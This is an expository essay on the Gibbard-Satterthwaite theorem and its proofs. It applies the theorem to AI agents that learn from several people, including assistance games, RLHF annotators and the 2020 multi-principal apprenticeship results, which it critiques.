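# The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and AI agents that serve several people

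## One AI agent, several people with different preferences

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions. The philosopher Allan Gibbard published it in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published his own proof in 1975. The theorem applies when a group must choose one of three or more options and its members might rank them in any order. Every rule for choosing without a lottery then either lets one fixed person decide or sometimes lets someone gain by lying about their preferences.

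Most discussions of the theorem are about voting, but it applies equally to an AI system that learns what several people want and then acts for all of them, because such a system also turns preferences into a decision. Economists call someone who acts on another person's behalf an agent, and the person they act for a principal. The usual example is an employee and an employer. Here the agent is an AI system and the principals are the people it serves.

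### With one principal, honesty is not a problem

The standard model of an AI agent with a single principal is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). It has two players, a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world and choose an action, and the state changes in response. A reward function then assigns a number to what happened. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values and has to learn more by watching the human. Both players receive the same reward, which is the human's.

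Each player follows a policy, a rule that picks an action, or assigns probabilities to actions, based on what the player has seen so far. The best pair of policies has the highest expected total reward. Because the two players receive identical rewards, they have no conflict of interest.

The model grew out of an older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward a person is pursuing from how they act. It learns from trajectories, the sequences of states a person passes through and actions they take. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces for a machine to learn from. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the demonstrator does the task as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected that efficient behaviour can be poor teaching. For example, someone who makes a quick cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee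 is.

Their small example about office supplies illustrates the point. A human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot starts out treating every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the human and one item of each kind is worth 1.00, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour would infer only that θ is below one half, act on the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers an even split and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on what the robot makes.

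The same calculation works for every other value of θ. Making one of each gives a total of 1 + 50 = 51, and making two staples gives 92(1 − θ), so the mixed demonstration is at least as good once θ reaches 41/92. By symmetry, it is worse than making two of the other item when θ is above 51/92.

In a narrow sense this human has misled the robot, which now takes θ to be 0.5 when it is 0.49, but the two share the same payoff, so both gain equally. In any assistance game, a person may have good reason to depart from literal behaviour, but whatever makes the person better off also makes the robot better off, and a robot that knows how people teach can correct for the departure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The robot estimated the reward better, and lost less reward afterwards, when demonstrations were planned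 to be informative than when they just collected as much reward as possible. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues computed solutions to bigger problems and found the same pattern, with the human teaching and the robot interpreting the behaviour as teaching. Researchers still build on the one-person model. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version with many rounds, in which preferences may change between rounds.

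In this model, with one principal, a machine falls short only because it lacks information about what the principal wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with economics, where an employee has desires of their own.

### A second principal changes the incentives

The 2016 paper mentions in passing that one could extend the game to a group of people with competing objectives. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues built such an extension in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), because recommendation systems, autonomous vehicles and parole algorithms all affect many people at once. In their model, one robot acts for several humans whose payoffs may differ widely. The robot can no longer share everyone's goal, so it pursues some combination of their goals while each human pursues their own. The 2020 paper therefore describes the game as "no longer fully cooperative".

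A mechanism is a rule that turns what the principals report or do into the AI's behaviour. A principal's utility is a number for how much they value an outcome, and social welfare is the sum (or average) of the principals' true utilities. There are other measures of social welfare, such as the utility of the worst-off principal, but the sum is the usual one and the one Fickinger and colleagues use.

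Suppose an agent has to choose one of three options, a, b and c, for two people, such as where to go on a shared holiday. It asks each person to rate every option from 0 to 1 and picks the option with the highest total. Principal 1's true values for a, b and c are 1, 0.6 and 0, and Principal 2's are 0.2, 0.7 and 1. Option b is neither person's favorite, but both find it acceptable.

| What the principals report | Sum for a | Sum for b | Sum for c | Choice | True value to principal 1 | True value to principal 2 |
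|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | b | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Principal 1 reports 0 for b | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | a | 1 | 0.2 |
| Each reports 1 for their favourite and 0 for the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 | a or c, by coin toss | 0.5 on average | 0.6 on average |

If both principals are honest, b wins. If principal 1 lies and reports any value below 0.5 for b, a wins, and principal 1 gets 1 instead of 0.6. Principal 2 then gets 0.2 instead of 0.7, so social welfare, which the agent was supposed to maximise, falls from 1.3 to 1.2. In the paperclip example, by contrast, the human's odd behaviour raised both the human's payoff and the machine's.

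Principal 2 can respond to principal 1's lie by lying too. An honest report would leave principal 2 with 0.2, but reporting 1 for c and 0 for everything else forces a tie between a and c. If a coin toss settles the tie, principal 2 can expect 0.6. The compromise b now gets no points, and expected social welfare falls to 1.1. Both people are worse off than if they had both told the truth. Each had a reason to lie, given what the other was doing or had done, and the agent can't tell from the reports that b was the best choice.

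Unlike principal 1, principal 2 cannot gain by lying if the other principal is honest. Option a already has a full point from principal 1 and c has none, so principal 2 can at most get c into a tie, and every tie principal 2 can create is worth less to them on average than the 0.7 they get from b. Whether someone can gain by lying depends on the particular preferences, and many combinations give nobody a reason to lie. But an agent that doesn't know the preferences in advance cannot know whether anyone has a reason to lie.

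Game theorists call a strategy dominant if it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other participants do. A mechanism is strategyproof (or dominant-strategy incentive-compatible) if honest reporting is dominant for every principal, so that nobody can gain by misreporting. Adding up reported utilities is not strategyproof, but lying is not dominant either. Suppose principal 2 reported 0, 0.7 and 1 for a, b and c. If principal 1 then reported 0 for b, options a and c would tie, giving principal 1 an average utility of 0.5. Honesty would have led to b, which is worth 0.6 to principal 1. Reporting 0.4 for b avoids the tie, but it isn't enough of a lie if principal 2 reports 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Then b still wins, and principal 1 would have had to report less than 0.2 for b to get a. No single report is best against everything principal 2 might say, so principal 1 has to guess.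 Much of the appeal of a strategyproof mechanism is that principals have no reason to make such guesses.

Real systems rarely ask people for utilities between 0 and 1, but they do learn from people who have an interest in the result. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Critch and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn conversation from the tweets it received. In under 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. They sent a great many messages and made them extreme, and Fickinger and colleagues compare the extremeness to exaggerated preferences that pull a compromise towards one side. The comparison is a bit loose, because Tay did not add up anyone's utilities, and the pranksters may have wanted exactly what they got, in which case their input was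 extreme but not dishonest. Still, the episode shows people choosing their input for its effect on the system.

A much more common channel today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores any response by how desirable people would find it. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The standard method treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared opinion. Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators want different things, fitting the reward model aggregates their preferences, whether or not anyone intended it. An annotator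 who cares how the finished model behaves is then in much the same position as principal 1.

### Fair aggregation is a separate question

The holiday example combined two people's preferences by adding up their utilities, but many researchers dispute that this is the right method. The most famous result in this debate is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow looked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. He required it to follow the group wherever everyone agrees, to order any two options based only on how people rank those two, and to have no dictator. He proved that no such rule exists when there are more than two options. Majority voting, for example, can fail to produce a ranking. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

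Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem answer different questions, though they look similar and are often mentioned together. Arrow's theorem is about whether there is a fair and coherent way to combine people's rankings, even when everyone's true ranking is known. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is about whether people will report their true rankings, whatever method the designer has chosen for combining them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that strategic voting played no part in Arrow's own presentation of his result, and that the field only took strategic voting seriously later.

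The holiday example also shows that solving Arrow's problem does not remove the incentive to lie. Arrow allowed only rankings, with no information about how strongly people feel or how one person's feelings compare with another's. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that numerical utilities alone do not help, but that some rules meet Arrow's other conditions once utilities can be compared between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains which kinds of comparison are enough. Adding up utilities, as the example does, requires a common unit, so that a gain of 0.1 means the same for principal 1 as for principal 2. That is a strong assumption, and Arrow thought such comparisons meaningless. With it, Arrow's theorem does not prevent the agent from choosing b, but principal 1 can still get a by lying. If anything, honesty matters more, because the agent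 now relies on how strongly people feel, which they can misstate without changing their ranking. For example, principal 1 could report 0.4 for b and still truthfully rank a first, b second and c last.

People may still report their preferences honestly. Principal 1 needed a fairly good idea of what principal 2 would report, and real people often lack that knowledge or the patience to work out how to use it. Some are just honest. Designers of voting rules have at times relied on that honesty. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed that voters rank the candidates and that each candidate earn points by position. Critics objected that a voter could help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. Borda is said to have replied indignantly that his scheme was meant for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who worked on voting in the Middle Ages,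 recommended that voters swear to tell the truth before voting.

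## The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and its proof

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, gave an example of the trick that Borda's critics complained about. Three voters rank four options, w, x, y and z. An option earns four points for each first place, three for each second, two for each third and one for each last. Voter 1 prefers the options in the order x, y, z, w, and voters 2 and 3 both prefer them in the order w, x, y, z. If everyone votes honestly, x beats w by 10 points to 9. But voter 3 would rather have w, and can get it by submitting w, y, z, x. Then x gets only 8 points, and w wins with 9.

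A different points scale might stop this particular lie. But in a 1961 paper about when voting games have a solution, the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson remarked in passing that it seemed unlikely that "there is any voting procedure in which it can never be advantageous" to vote insincerely. Salles quotes the passage in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting* and ranks the later Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem among the six major pieces of modern social choice theory.

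Gibbard published the proof twelve years later. Satterthwaite, working independently, circulated *The Existence of a Strategy Proof Voting Procedure* (1973) as a discussion paper, and then *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions* (1974), which has the same title as his 1975 journal article. Dummett published his own proof in 1984. He required that there be no dictator and that nobody have that kind of power over even a single outcome. Fewer mechanisms meet this stronger requirement, so his impossibility result is slightly weaker. Salles still admired the proof because it works with regions, boundaries and paths, which is unexpected from a logician.

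### The statement

Each principal reports a ranking of every outcome on a finite list, from best to worst and without ties. The mechanism f turns these reports into one outcome from the list. With two principals, f(R₁, R₂) is the outcome when principal 1 reports R₁ and principal 2 reports R₂. An outcome is possible if at least one combination of reports leads to it.

In this notation, the mechanism is strategyproof for principal 1 if f(R₁, R₂) is at least as high in R₁ as f(Q, R₂), for every true ranking R₁, every false report Q and every report R₂ by the other principal. The mechanism is dictatorial if one fixed principal always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes.

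By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, every strategyproof mechanism that does not use chance is dictatorial if the principals may hold any ranking and at least three outcomes are possible.

The converse is also true when nobody has ties in their ranking. A dictator gets their favourite by being honest, and nobody else's report affects the outcome, so nobody has a reason to lie. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) therefore presents the theorem as an equivalence. The theorem also holds if principals may be indifferent between outcomes, although a dictator with several equal favourites gets just one of them.

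We can ignore any outcome on the list that never occurs, whatever the principals report. From here on, "favourite" means the favourite among the possible outcomes, and "everything" means all the possible outcomes.

### The proof for two principals

The shortest proof uses option sets. Arunava Sen (2001), not the Amartya Sen who worked on Arrow's problem, credits the technique to Salvador Barberà's 1983 work and to Barberà and Peleg's *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences* (1990).

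For a fixed report R from principal 2, the option set O(R) contains every outcome principal 1 can obtain by submitting some ranking. If the mechanism is strategyproof, principal 1 must get their favorite outcome in O(R) by reporting honestly. If honesty gave them a worse outcome, they could submit the ranking that produces their favorite instead.

So principal 2's report determines a set of outcomes, and principal 1 in effect chooses from that set. The proof shows that the set contains either exactly one outcome or every outcome, and that the same case holds whatever principal 2 reports.

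Step 1 shows that a shared favourite always wins. Suppose both principals rank t first. Since t is a possible outcome, some pair of reports, Q₁ and Q₂, leads to it. If principal 1 replaces Q₁ with their honest ranking while principal 2 still reports Q₂, the outcome must stay t, because otherwise principal 1 would do better to lie and report Q₁. If principal 2 then replaces Q₂ with their honest ranking, the outcome must again stay t, because otherwise principal 2 would do better to report Q₂. Principal 1 can therefore always get principal 2's favourite by ranking it first as well, so the favourite in R is always in O(R).

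Step 2 shows that the menu has either one item or every item. Let t be the favourite in R, and suppose that O(R) contains some other outcome x but lacks some outcome y. Consider a second report by principal 2, R′, with t first and y second, and two reports by principal 1, both with y first. The table gives the outcome for each combination.

| Principal 1's report | Principal 2 reports R | Principal 2 reports R′ (t first, y second) |
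|---|---|---|
| y first, x second | x | y |
| y first, t second | t | y |

When principal 2 reports R, principal 1 can't have y and gets their second choice, which is x in the top row and t in the bottom row.

The top right entry must be y. A principal 2 whose true ranking is R′ could get y by ranking it first, because principal 1 also ranks it first and a shared favourite wins. Reporting R′ must therefore give them y or something they like better, and the only thing they like better is t. The entry can't be t, because then a principal 2 whose true ranking is R could report R′ and get t, their favourite, instead of x.

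It follows that y is in O(R′). Principal 1 ranks y first in the bottom row too, so the bottom right entry is also y. In that row, a principal 2 whose true ranking is R′ gets y by reporting honestly but could get t by reporting R, so the mechanism is not strategyproof. Therefore, if the mechanism is strategyproof, O(R) contains either t alone or every alternative.

A veto rule that seems a reasonable way to share power shows the problem. Principal 2 strikes out the outcome they rank last among a, b and c, and principal 1 chooses between the other two, so the menu always has two of the three outcomes. Suppose principal 1's order is c, a, b and principal 2's is a, c, b. If principal 2 is honest, they strike out b and principal 1 picks c. If principal 2 pretends to like c least, principal 1 has to choose between a and b, and picks a, principal 2's favorite. The veto rule produces exactly the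 entries in the table, with a, b and c in place of t, x and y.

The third step is to show that the menu is always the same kind, whatever principal 2 reports. Suppose that one report, R, gives a menu containing only t, the outcome R ranks first, and that another report, S, gives the full menu. When principal 2 reports S, principal 1 gets their own favourite. Now suppose that S is principal 2's true ranking, that it places some outcome z below t, and that z is principal 1's favourite. Principal 2 then has a reason to lie, because reporting S gets them z and reporting R gets them t. So every report with a full menu must rank t last.

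This includes S. Let s be the favourite in S, and consider a report T with s first, t second and everything else below. The proof needs a third outcome here because T must rank something below t. T does not rank t last, so it can't give the full menu, and by Step 2 its menu must be s alone. A principal 2 whose true ranking is S therefore gains by lying, because reporting T guarantees s, while reporting S leaves the choice to principal 1, who may want something else.

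So either every report by principal 2 gives the full menu, or every report gives just one item. If the menu is always full, principal 1 always gets their favourite and is the dictator. If it always has one item, that item is always principal 2's favourite, so principal 2 is the dictator. This completes the proof for two principals.

### More than two principals

Sen proved the two-person case first and then added people one at a time by treating two people as one. The lecture notes *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (Demuynck, 2026) use the same method.

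With three principals, we consider only situations in which principals 1 and 2 submit the same ranking. The mechanism then works like a two-person mechanism, with the pair in one role and principal 3 in the other. The pair can't gain by lying together, because if both hold the same true ranking and switch to another report one after the other, neither switch can improve the outcome for them. Every outcome is still possible, because the argument in Step 1 works for any number of people. The two-person theorem therefore applies, and either principal 3 or the pair dictates.

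Suppose first that principal 3 dictates whenever principals 1 and 2 submit the same ranking. Then principal 3 also dictates when their rankings differ. Take any three reports and call the outcome x. Let principal 1 switch to a ranking with x on top, and then let principal 2 switch to that same ranking. By the reasoning in Step 1, the outcome stays x after each switch. Principals 1 and 2 now agree, so x must be principal 3's favourite.

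Suppose instead that the pair dictates. If principal 3's report is held fixed, the result is a strategyproof mechanism for principals 1 and 2 in which every outcome is still possible, so one of them dictates. If a different report by principal 3 could change which one dictates, principal 3 could choose between principal 1's favourite and principal 2's, and would lie whenever an honest report produced the one principal 3 liked less. Strategyproofness rules this out, so the same person dictates whatever principal 3 reports. The same reasoning extends the theorem from three principals to four, and so on.

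### The route through Arrow's theorem, and computer-checked proofs

The traditional proof, also Gibbard's, uses Arrow's theorem. It builds a ranking for the group from a strategyproof mechanism under which every outcome is possible. To compare a with b, we move both to the top of everyone's ranking, without changing which of the two each person prefers, and see which one the mechanism picks.

This method works because strategyproof mechanisms are monotonic, meaning that a winning outcome still wins after rankings change if it has not fallen behind any other outcome in anyone's ranking. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) cites as well known that a mechanism is strategyproof with every outcome possible exactly when it is monotonic and picks an outcome whenever everyone ranks it first. Monotonicity prevents cycles in the group ranking and makes the group's order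 of a and b depend only on how people rank those two, which is one of Arrow's conditions. Because shared favourites win, the group ranking also follows any unanimous preference, which is Arrow's other condition. With at least three outcomes, Arrow's theorem then implies that one person dictates the group ranking, and that person also dictates the mechanism's choice.

In *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (2009), the computer scientist Tobias Nipkow verified this derivation with Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. In doing so, he found missing cases in published proofs of Arrow's theorem, one in a journal article by the economist John Geanakoplos and another in a textbook chapter by Noam Nisan. Nisan had also dismissed the last step of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite proof, from dictating the ranking to dictating the choice, as "obvious", but Nipkow needed a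 separate monotonicity argument for it. He repaired all of these gaps, and both theorems still hold.

More recently, Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026) included both theorems in *EconCSLib*, a library for another proof assistant, Lean. The team wrote its more than 40,000 lines of code with considerable help from AI tools. They found the tools very effective at filling in routine proofs but less reliable at stating a theorem so that it captured the intended idea, which the researchers had to check themselves. A proof assistant confirms that a conclusion follows from its premises, but someone still has to judge whether those premises describe a real group of people.

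### What each premise does

Plain majority voting is strategyproof when there are only two possible outcomes. A vote for the outcome you like less can only help that outcome, so you have no reason to cast one. A rule that requires two thirds of the votes for a change is also strategyproof. A mechanism that can only produce two outcomes is called a duple.

Step 3 of the proof also fails when there are only two outcomes. Suppose an agent serving two people picks b if both prefer it, and otherwise picks a. Principal 1's menu is a alone if principal 2 ranks a first, and a and b if principal 2 ranks b first. The menu changes size with principal 2's report, yet neither person can gain by lying, and neither is a dictator. With a third outcome, we could use the report T to find a profitable lie, but with only two there is nothing to rank below t.

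Narrowing a decision down to two options and then holding a majority vote gets around the theorem only if nobody's report affects which two options reach the vote. If people's rankings determine the shortlist, more than two outcomes are possible overall, and the theorem applies to the whole procedure. Somebody may then gain by lying at the shortlisting stage.

A constant mechanism returns the same outcome whatever anyone reports, so it is strategyproof because no one can gain by misreporting. The theorem does not cover it because it has only one possible outcome. A dictatorship is also strategyproof, but it responds to one person's preferences. In his lecture slides, Nisarg Shah lists both as strategyproof rules and calls them unsatisfactory in most cases.

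The proof also depends on the unrestricted domain, the assumption that a principal may hold any ranking. Step 2 uses particular rankings that may be absurd in a given setting. Suppose two people share a thermostat with settings of 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and the agent picks the lower of their two favourites. If principal 2's favourite is 20, principal 1 can get 18 or 20 but not 22, which is the kind of partial menu that Step 2 rules out. But the profitable lie in Step 2 requires a principal 1 who ranks 22 first, 18 second and 20 last. If nobody has that ranking, the rule can be strategyproof.

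Finally, the theorem requires the mechanism to be deterministic. If a mechanism picks one principal at random and selects that person's favourite outcome, nobody has a reason to lie, even though no one person always decides.

### How little the theorem claims about lying

The theorem establishes only that, in any mechanism that meets its conditions and has no dictator, some person in some situation can gain by lying. That situation may be rare. The proof is by contradiction, so it doesn't give a practical method of finding the lie. How often such lies exist and how hard they are to find depend on the mechanism and the people using it.

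The theorem also does not imply that lying about one's preferences is wrong, or even that it harms the others. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" as a purely technical term for strategically misreporting one's preferences, and separately discusses why it can be undesirable.

The theorem exempts a dictatorship only if the dictator gets their way every time, so giving one person almost all the power doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Suppose an agent serves 100 people and gives principal 1 their favourite unless the other 99 all rank the same outcome first, in which case that outcome wins. Principal 1 will decide almost everything, but this isn't a dictatorship in the theorem's sense, so somebody must sometimes gain by lying. Say principal 1 wants a, 98 of the others want c, and the last person likes b best, then c, then a. If that person is honest,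 a wins, but if they claim to like c best, c wins, which they prefer.

### Mechanisms that return several winners

The theorem assumes that the mechanism returns exactly one outcome. Real procedures sometimes return several, as in a tie or a shortlist. It then isn't obvious what counts as a gain, because a principal has to compare sets of outcomes without knowing which outcome in each set would come about.

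The political scientists John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz dealt with this by considering optimists, who judge a set by its best member, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. Suppose there are at least three outcomes and each can be the sole winner. Duggan and Schwartz proved that if neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain by lying, there must be a weak dictator, a person whose favourite is always among the winners.

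A weak dictator is much less alarming than a dictator, because everyone can be a weak dictator at the same time. If the agent returns the set of everyone's favourites, an optimist gains nothing by lying because their best outcome is already in the set, and neither does a pessimist, who can't remove anyone else's favourite. But if the agent eventually has to do one thing, a further rule must choose from the set. If that rule doesn't involve chance, the two stages together form a deterministic mechanism with a single winner, and the original theorem applies to it.

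### Any deterministic procedure, including scores

Rankings leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the holiday example, principal 1's ranking doesn't show how much they liked the compromise, b. If the theorem depended only on this missing information, an agent could escape it by asking for numerical utilities.

Collecting scores instead of rankings doesn't avoid the theorem. Suppose two people rank three options the same way, but one values them at 1, 0.6 and 0 and the other at 1, 0.1 and 0. Put each of them in turn in the role of principal 1, with the other principals' reports unchanged. If a deterministic mechanism gave them different outcomes, both would prefer the same one of the two, and whoever got the worse outcome would gain by submitting the other's scores. A strategyproof mechanism must therefore give them the same outcome. This means that a deterministic,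 strategyproof mechanism can use only how people rank the options, not how strongly they feel, so the theorem for rankings applies to it.

Gibbard's own result is broader still. He defined a game form as any scheme in which the outcome depends on what individuals do. Their actions, which he called strategies, can be of any kind, including rankings, scores and bids. A game form differs from a game only in not specifying how much each player values the outcomes. If a procedure has several rounds, a strategy is a full plan of what to do in each round, depending on what has happened so far.

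In such a general setting there may be no such thing as an honest action. Under approval voting, for instance, each person marks the options they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. Suppose that a principal prefers a to b and b to c, and that ties go to whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Marking a alone and marking both a and b are each consistent with this order of preference. If there are two other voters, and one marks b alone while the other marks a and b, the principal should mark a alone, which produces a tie that a wins. But if one marks c alone and the other marks b and c, marking a alone lets c win, while marking both a and b makes b the winner, so no ballot is best in both situations.

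Gibbard therefore used a condition that doesn't refer to honesty. He called a game form straightforward if every participant, whatever their preferences, has an action that is best whatever the others do. He proved that a straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial, which here means that one participant can bring about any possible outcome, whatever the others do.

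The proof turns any straightforward game form into a mechanism in which principals report their rankings. For each ranking a principal might hold, we pick one action that is best for that principal whatever the others do. An imagined intermediary then asks all the principals for their rankings and performs the matching actions for them. Charlotte Vlek, in the slides *Allan Gibbard*, writes the new mechanism as v(P₁, …, Pₙ) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ)), where g is the original game form, P₁ is principal 1's ranking, and σ₁(P₁) is the action picked for principal 1 with that ranking.

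The new mechanism is strategyproof because a false report would only make the intermediary take some other action, and the action that matches the true ranking is at least as good as any other.

The new mechanism also has the same possible outcomes as the original. Take any outcome x that some combination of actions produces, and suppose x is everyone's favourite. Replace the actions one at a time with the ones the intermediary would perform. Each replacement leaves the outcome at x, because the new action is at least as good for that person as the old one, and nothing else is as good for them as x. So if the original had at least three possible outcomes, the new mechanism does too, and by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem it has a dictator.

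The new mechanism's dictator has the same power in the original game form. Suppose the dictator's favourite is x and they take the matching action, but the others' actions lead to a different outcome, y. Now suppose everyone else's favourite is y, and replace their actions one at a time with the ones the intermediary would take. By the same reasoning as before, the outcome stays y. The new mechanism would then return y when its dictator wanted x, which is impossible.

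The converse of this result is false, unlike the converse of the theorem for strict rankings. Suppose principal 1 may either name the outcome or abstain, in which case the others decide by Borda's points system. Principal 1 can impose any outcome, so the game form is dictatorial. But the other principals must still choose their ballots in case principal 1 abstains, and under Borda's system each one's best ballot depends on how the rest vote.

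## The 2020 impossibility argument for AI systems that learn from several people

Gibbard's result covers any procedure in which the outcome depends on what people do. When people show a machine how they would carry out a task, their demonstrations also affect an outcome. Fickinger and colleagues used this to extend the theorem to AI systems that learn from several people's demonstrations, in a July workshop paper that was the first of their two 2020 papers.

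### The model

The setting is called multi-principal apprenticeship learning because the AI learns like an apprentice who watches experts at work. The world model consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, the probabilities of the possible starting states, and a number of time steps. This is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, but without rewards. Instead, each of N people, called principals, has a private reward function that assigns a number to every state. A trajectory's value to a principal is the total of these numbers for the states it passes through.

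In the learning phase, each principal acts in the world and produces one or more trajectories, which the AI observes. In the deployment phase, the AI acts in the same world. The mechanism takes everyone's demonstrations and returns a policy.

The designer also picks a welfare function, which combines the principals' reward functions into one for the AI to maximise. The July paper leaves this choice open. One possible mechanism runs inverse reinforcement learning on each principal's demonstrations, uses the welfare function to combine the estimated rewards, and computes the policy that maximises the result. If the estimates are uncertain, the AI can maximise the average of the combined reward over the possibilities.

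All this assumes that the demonstrations reflect what people want. But each principal has a stake in both phases, which the July paper writes as

U = α · V(own demonstrations) + (1 − α) · V(the AI's policy),

where V is the expected total reward according to that principal's own reward function. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from person to person. It goes up with the number of demonstrations someone gives and down with the number of times the AI acts. If every demonstration and every run of the AI count equally, p demonstrations and k runs give α = p/(p + k). Someone who demonstrates a task once to a robot that then does it 99 times has an α of 0.01.

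The principals don't interfere with each other in the learning phase. But the AI's policy depends on everyone's demonstrations, so one principal's best demonstration may depend on what the others show.

### Why small stakes turn demonstrations into votes

In the simplest world there are no states to move between, and each action has its own reward. A person gives a demonstration by picking an action, and the AI then picks one for everybody. The July paper points out that this is a voting system in which people also get an immediate reward from the action they vote for.

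Suppose five principals each demonstrate a, b or c. The AI adopts the option it saw most often, and a tie between b and c goes to c. Principal 1 values a, b and c at 1, 0.6 and 0, as in the holiday example. Two of the others demonstrate b and two demonstrate c. If principal 1 honestly demonstrates a, the AI picks c, and principal 1's utility is α · 1 + (1 − α) · 0 = α. If principal 1 demonstrates b instead, b wins, and the utility is 0.6 in both phases. Principal 1 therefore gains by lying whenever α is below 0.6.

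The July paper's Theorem 2 generalises this. For sufficiently small α, a deterministic mechanism is straightforward only if it is a duple or one principal can choose among all possible trajectories. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this to Gibbard's 1973 theorem and leave out the details, but we can fill them in.

If α is zero, the principals care only about what the AI does, so their demonstrations are actions in a game form. Gibbard's theorem then applies if its other premises hold. In that case, unless the mechanism is one of the two exceptions, at least one principal has no demonstration that gets them the best available outcome in every situation.

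Now let α be slightly above zero. With a finite number of possible outcomes, there is a smallest nonzero difference, δ, between the values this principal places on any two outcomes. In the learning phase, one demonstration can be worth at most D more than another. As long as αD < (1 − α)δ, the learning phase can't outweigh the gain from switching, and the principal still has no demonstration that is always best. How small α has to be therefore depends on the world and on what people want.

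Theorem 3 covers mechanisms that use chance and rests on Gibbard's 1978 theorem. Any straightforward mechanism must be a probability mixture of duples and unilateral mechanisms. In a unilateral mechanism, one principal chooses from a fixed set of lotteries over trajectories. Theorem 3 applies only to "versatile" policies, which are dominant for some utilities and stay dominant when those utilities change slightly in any direction.

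Both theorems constrain every mechanism that responds to several people, whatever welfare function the designer wants to maximise. Switching from the sum of the rewards to the lowest reward therefore doesn't remove the constraints.

### The December version drops the demonstration payoff

In the follow-up with Critch, from December 2020, each principal demonstrates one trajectory and the AI produces one trajectory. The principals choose their demonstrations only to maximize their expected reward from the AI's trajectory, so the impossibility result has no α. Because the numbers of states, actions and steps are finite, so is the number of trajectories, and Fickinger and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is a game form in Gibbard's sense. They then apply his 1978 theorem, which covers both deterministic mechanisms and lotteries.

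This is simpler, because nobody has to work out how small the demonstration payoff must be, but it describes only people who neither gain nor lose anything by demonstrating. The demonstration payoff returns later in the paper as a way round the theorem, with a weight of β on the demonstration and 1 on the AI's behaviour. When β is large, demonstrating honestly can be a principal's best choice. The two formulations are equivalent, with β = α/(1 − α), because dividing a principal's utility by 1 − α doesn't change which demonstration is best.

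The December paper also explains why it doesn't escape the theorem by restricting preferences, as economists often do. One common restriction is that each person has a single ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it. Another is that people value money in a simple way and can make or receive payments. Fickinger and colleagues reply that reward functions for real tasks can have many separate peaks, and that no money changes hands between the AI and its users. These are reasonable grounds for rejecting those two restrictions, but they don't show that the principals might rank the outcomes in any order, which the theorem requires.

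### Rewards that add up restrict the rankings

Neither 2020 paper checks this premise. A check shows that the model rules out many rankings, because the value of a trajectory is the sum of the values of its states.

Suppose a world has two states, X and Y. After a neutral start, the AI takes two steps and can choose either state at each one. A principal values each step in X at x and each step in Y at y. Staying in X is worth 2x, staying in Y is worth 2y, and visiting each once is worth x + y, which is halfway between. The mixed trajectory can therefore never be strictly best or strictly worst, so only two of the six ways to rank the three outcomes without ties can occur: X twice, then mixed, then Y twice, or the reverse.

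In this world Theorem 2 is false as stated. Let principal 1 decide where the AI spends the first step and principal 2 where it spends the second. The AI takes the state each principal's demonstration visited more often as that principal's choice, and treats a draw as a choice of X. A principal who prefers X should demonstrate X twice, whatever the other principal does. That puts the AI in X for the step this principal controls, and nothing they do affects the other step. It also earns them the most in the learning phase, so it is the best demonstration for every α. The mechanism is straightforward, every trajectory is possible, and neither principal can make the AI stay in X for both steps.

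The December version has the same problem. It assigns rewards to pairs of states and actions but still sums them, so a world with one state and two actions gives the same counterexample.

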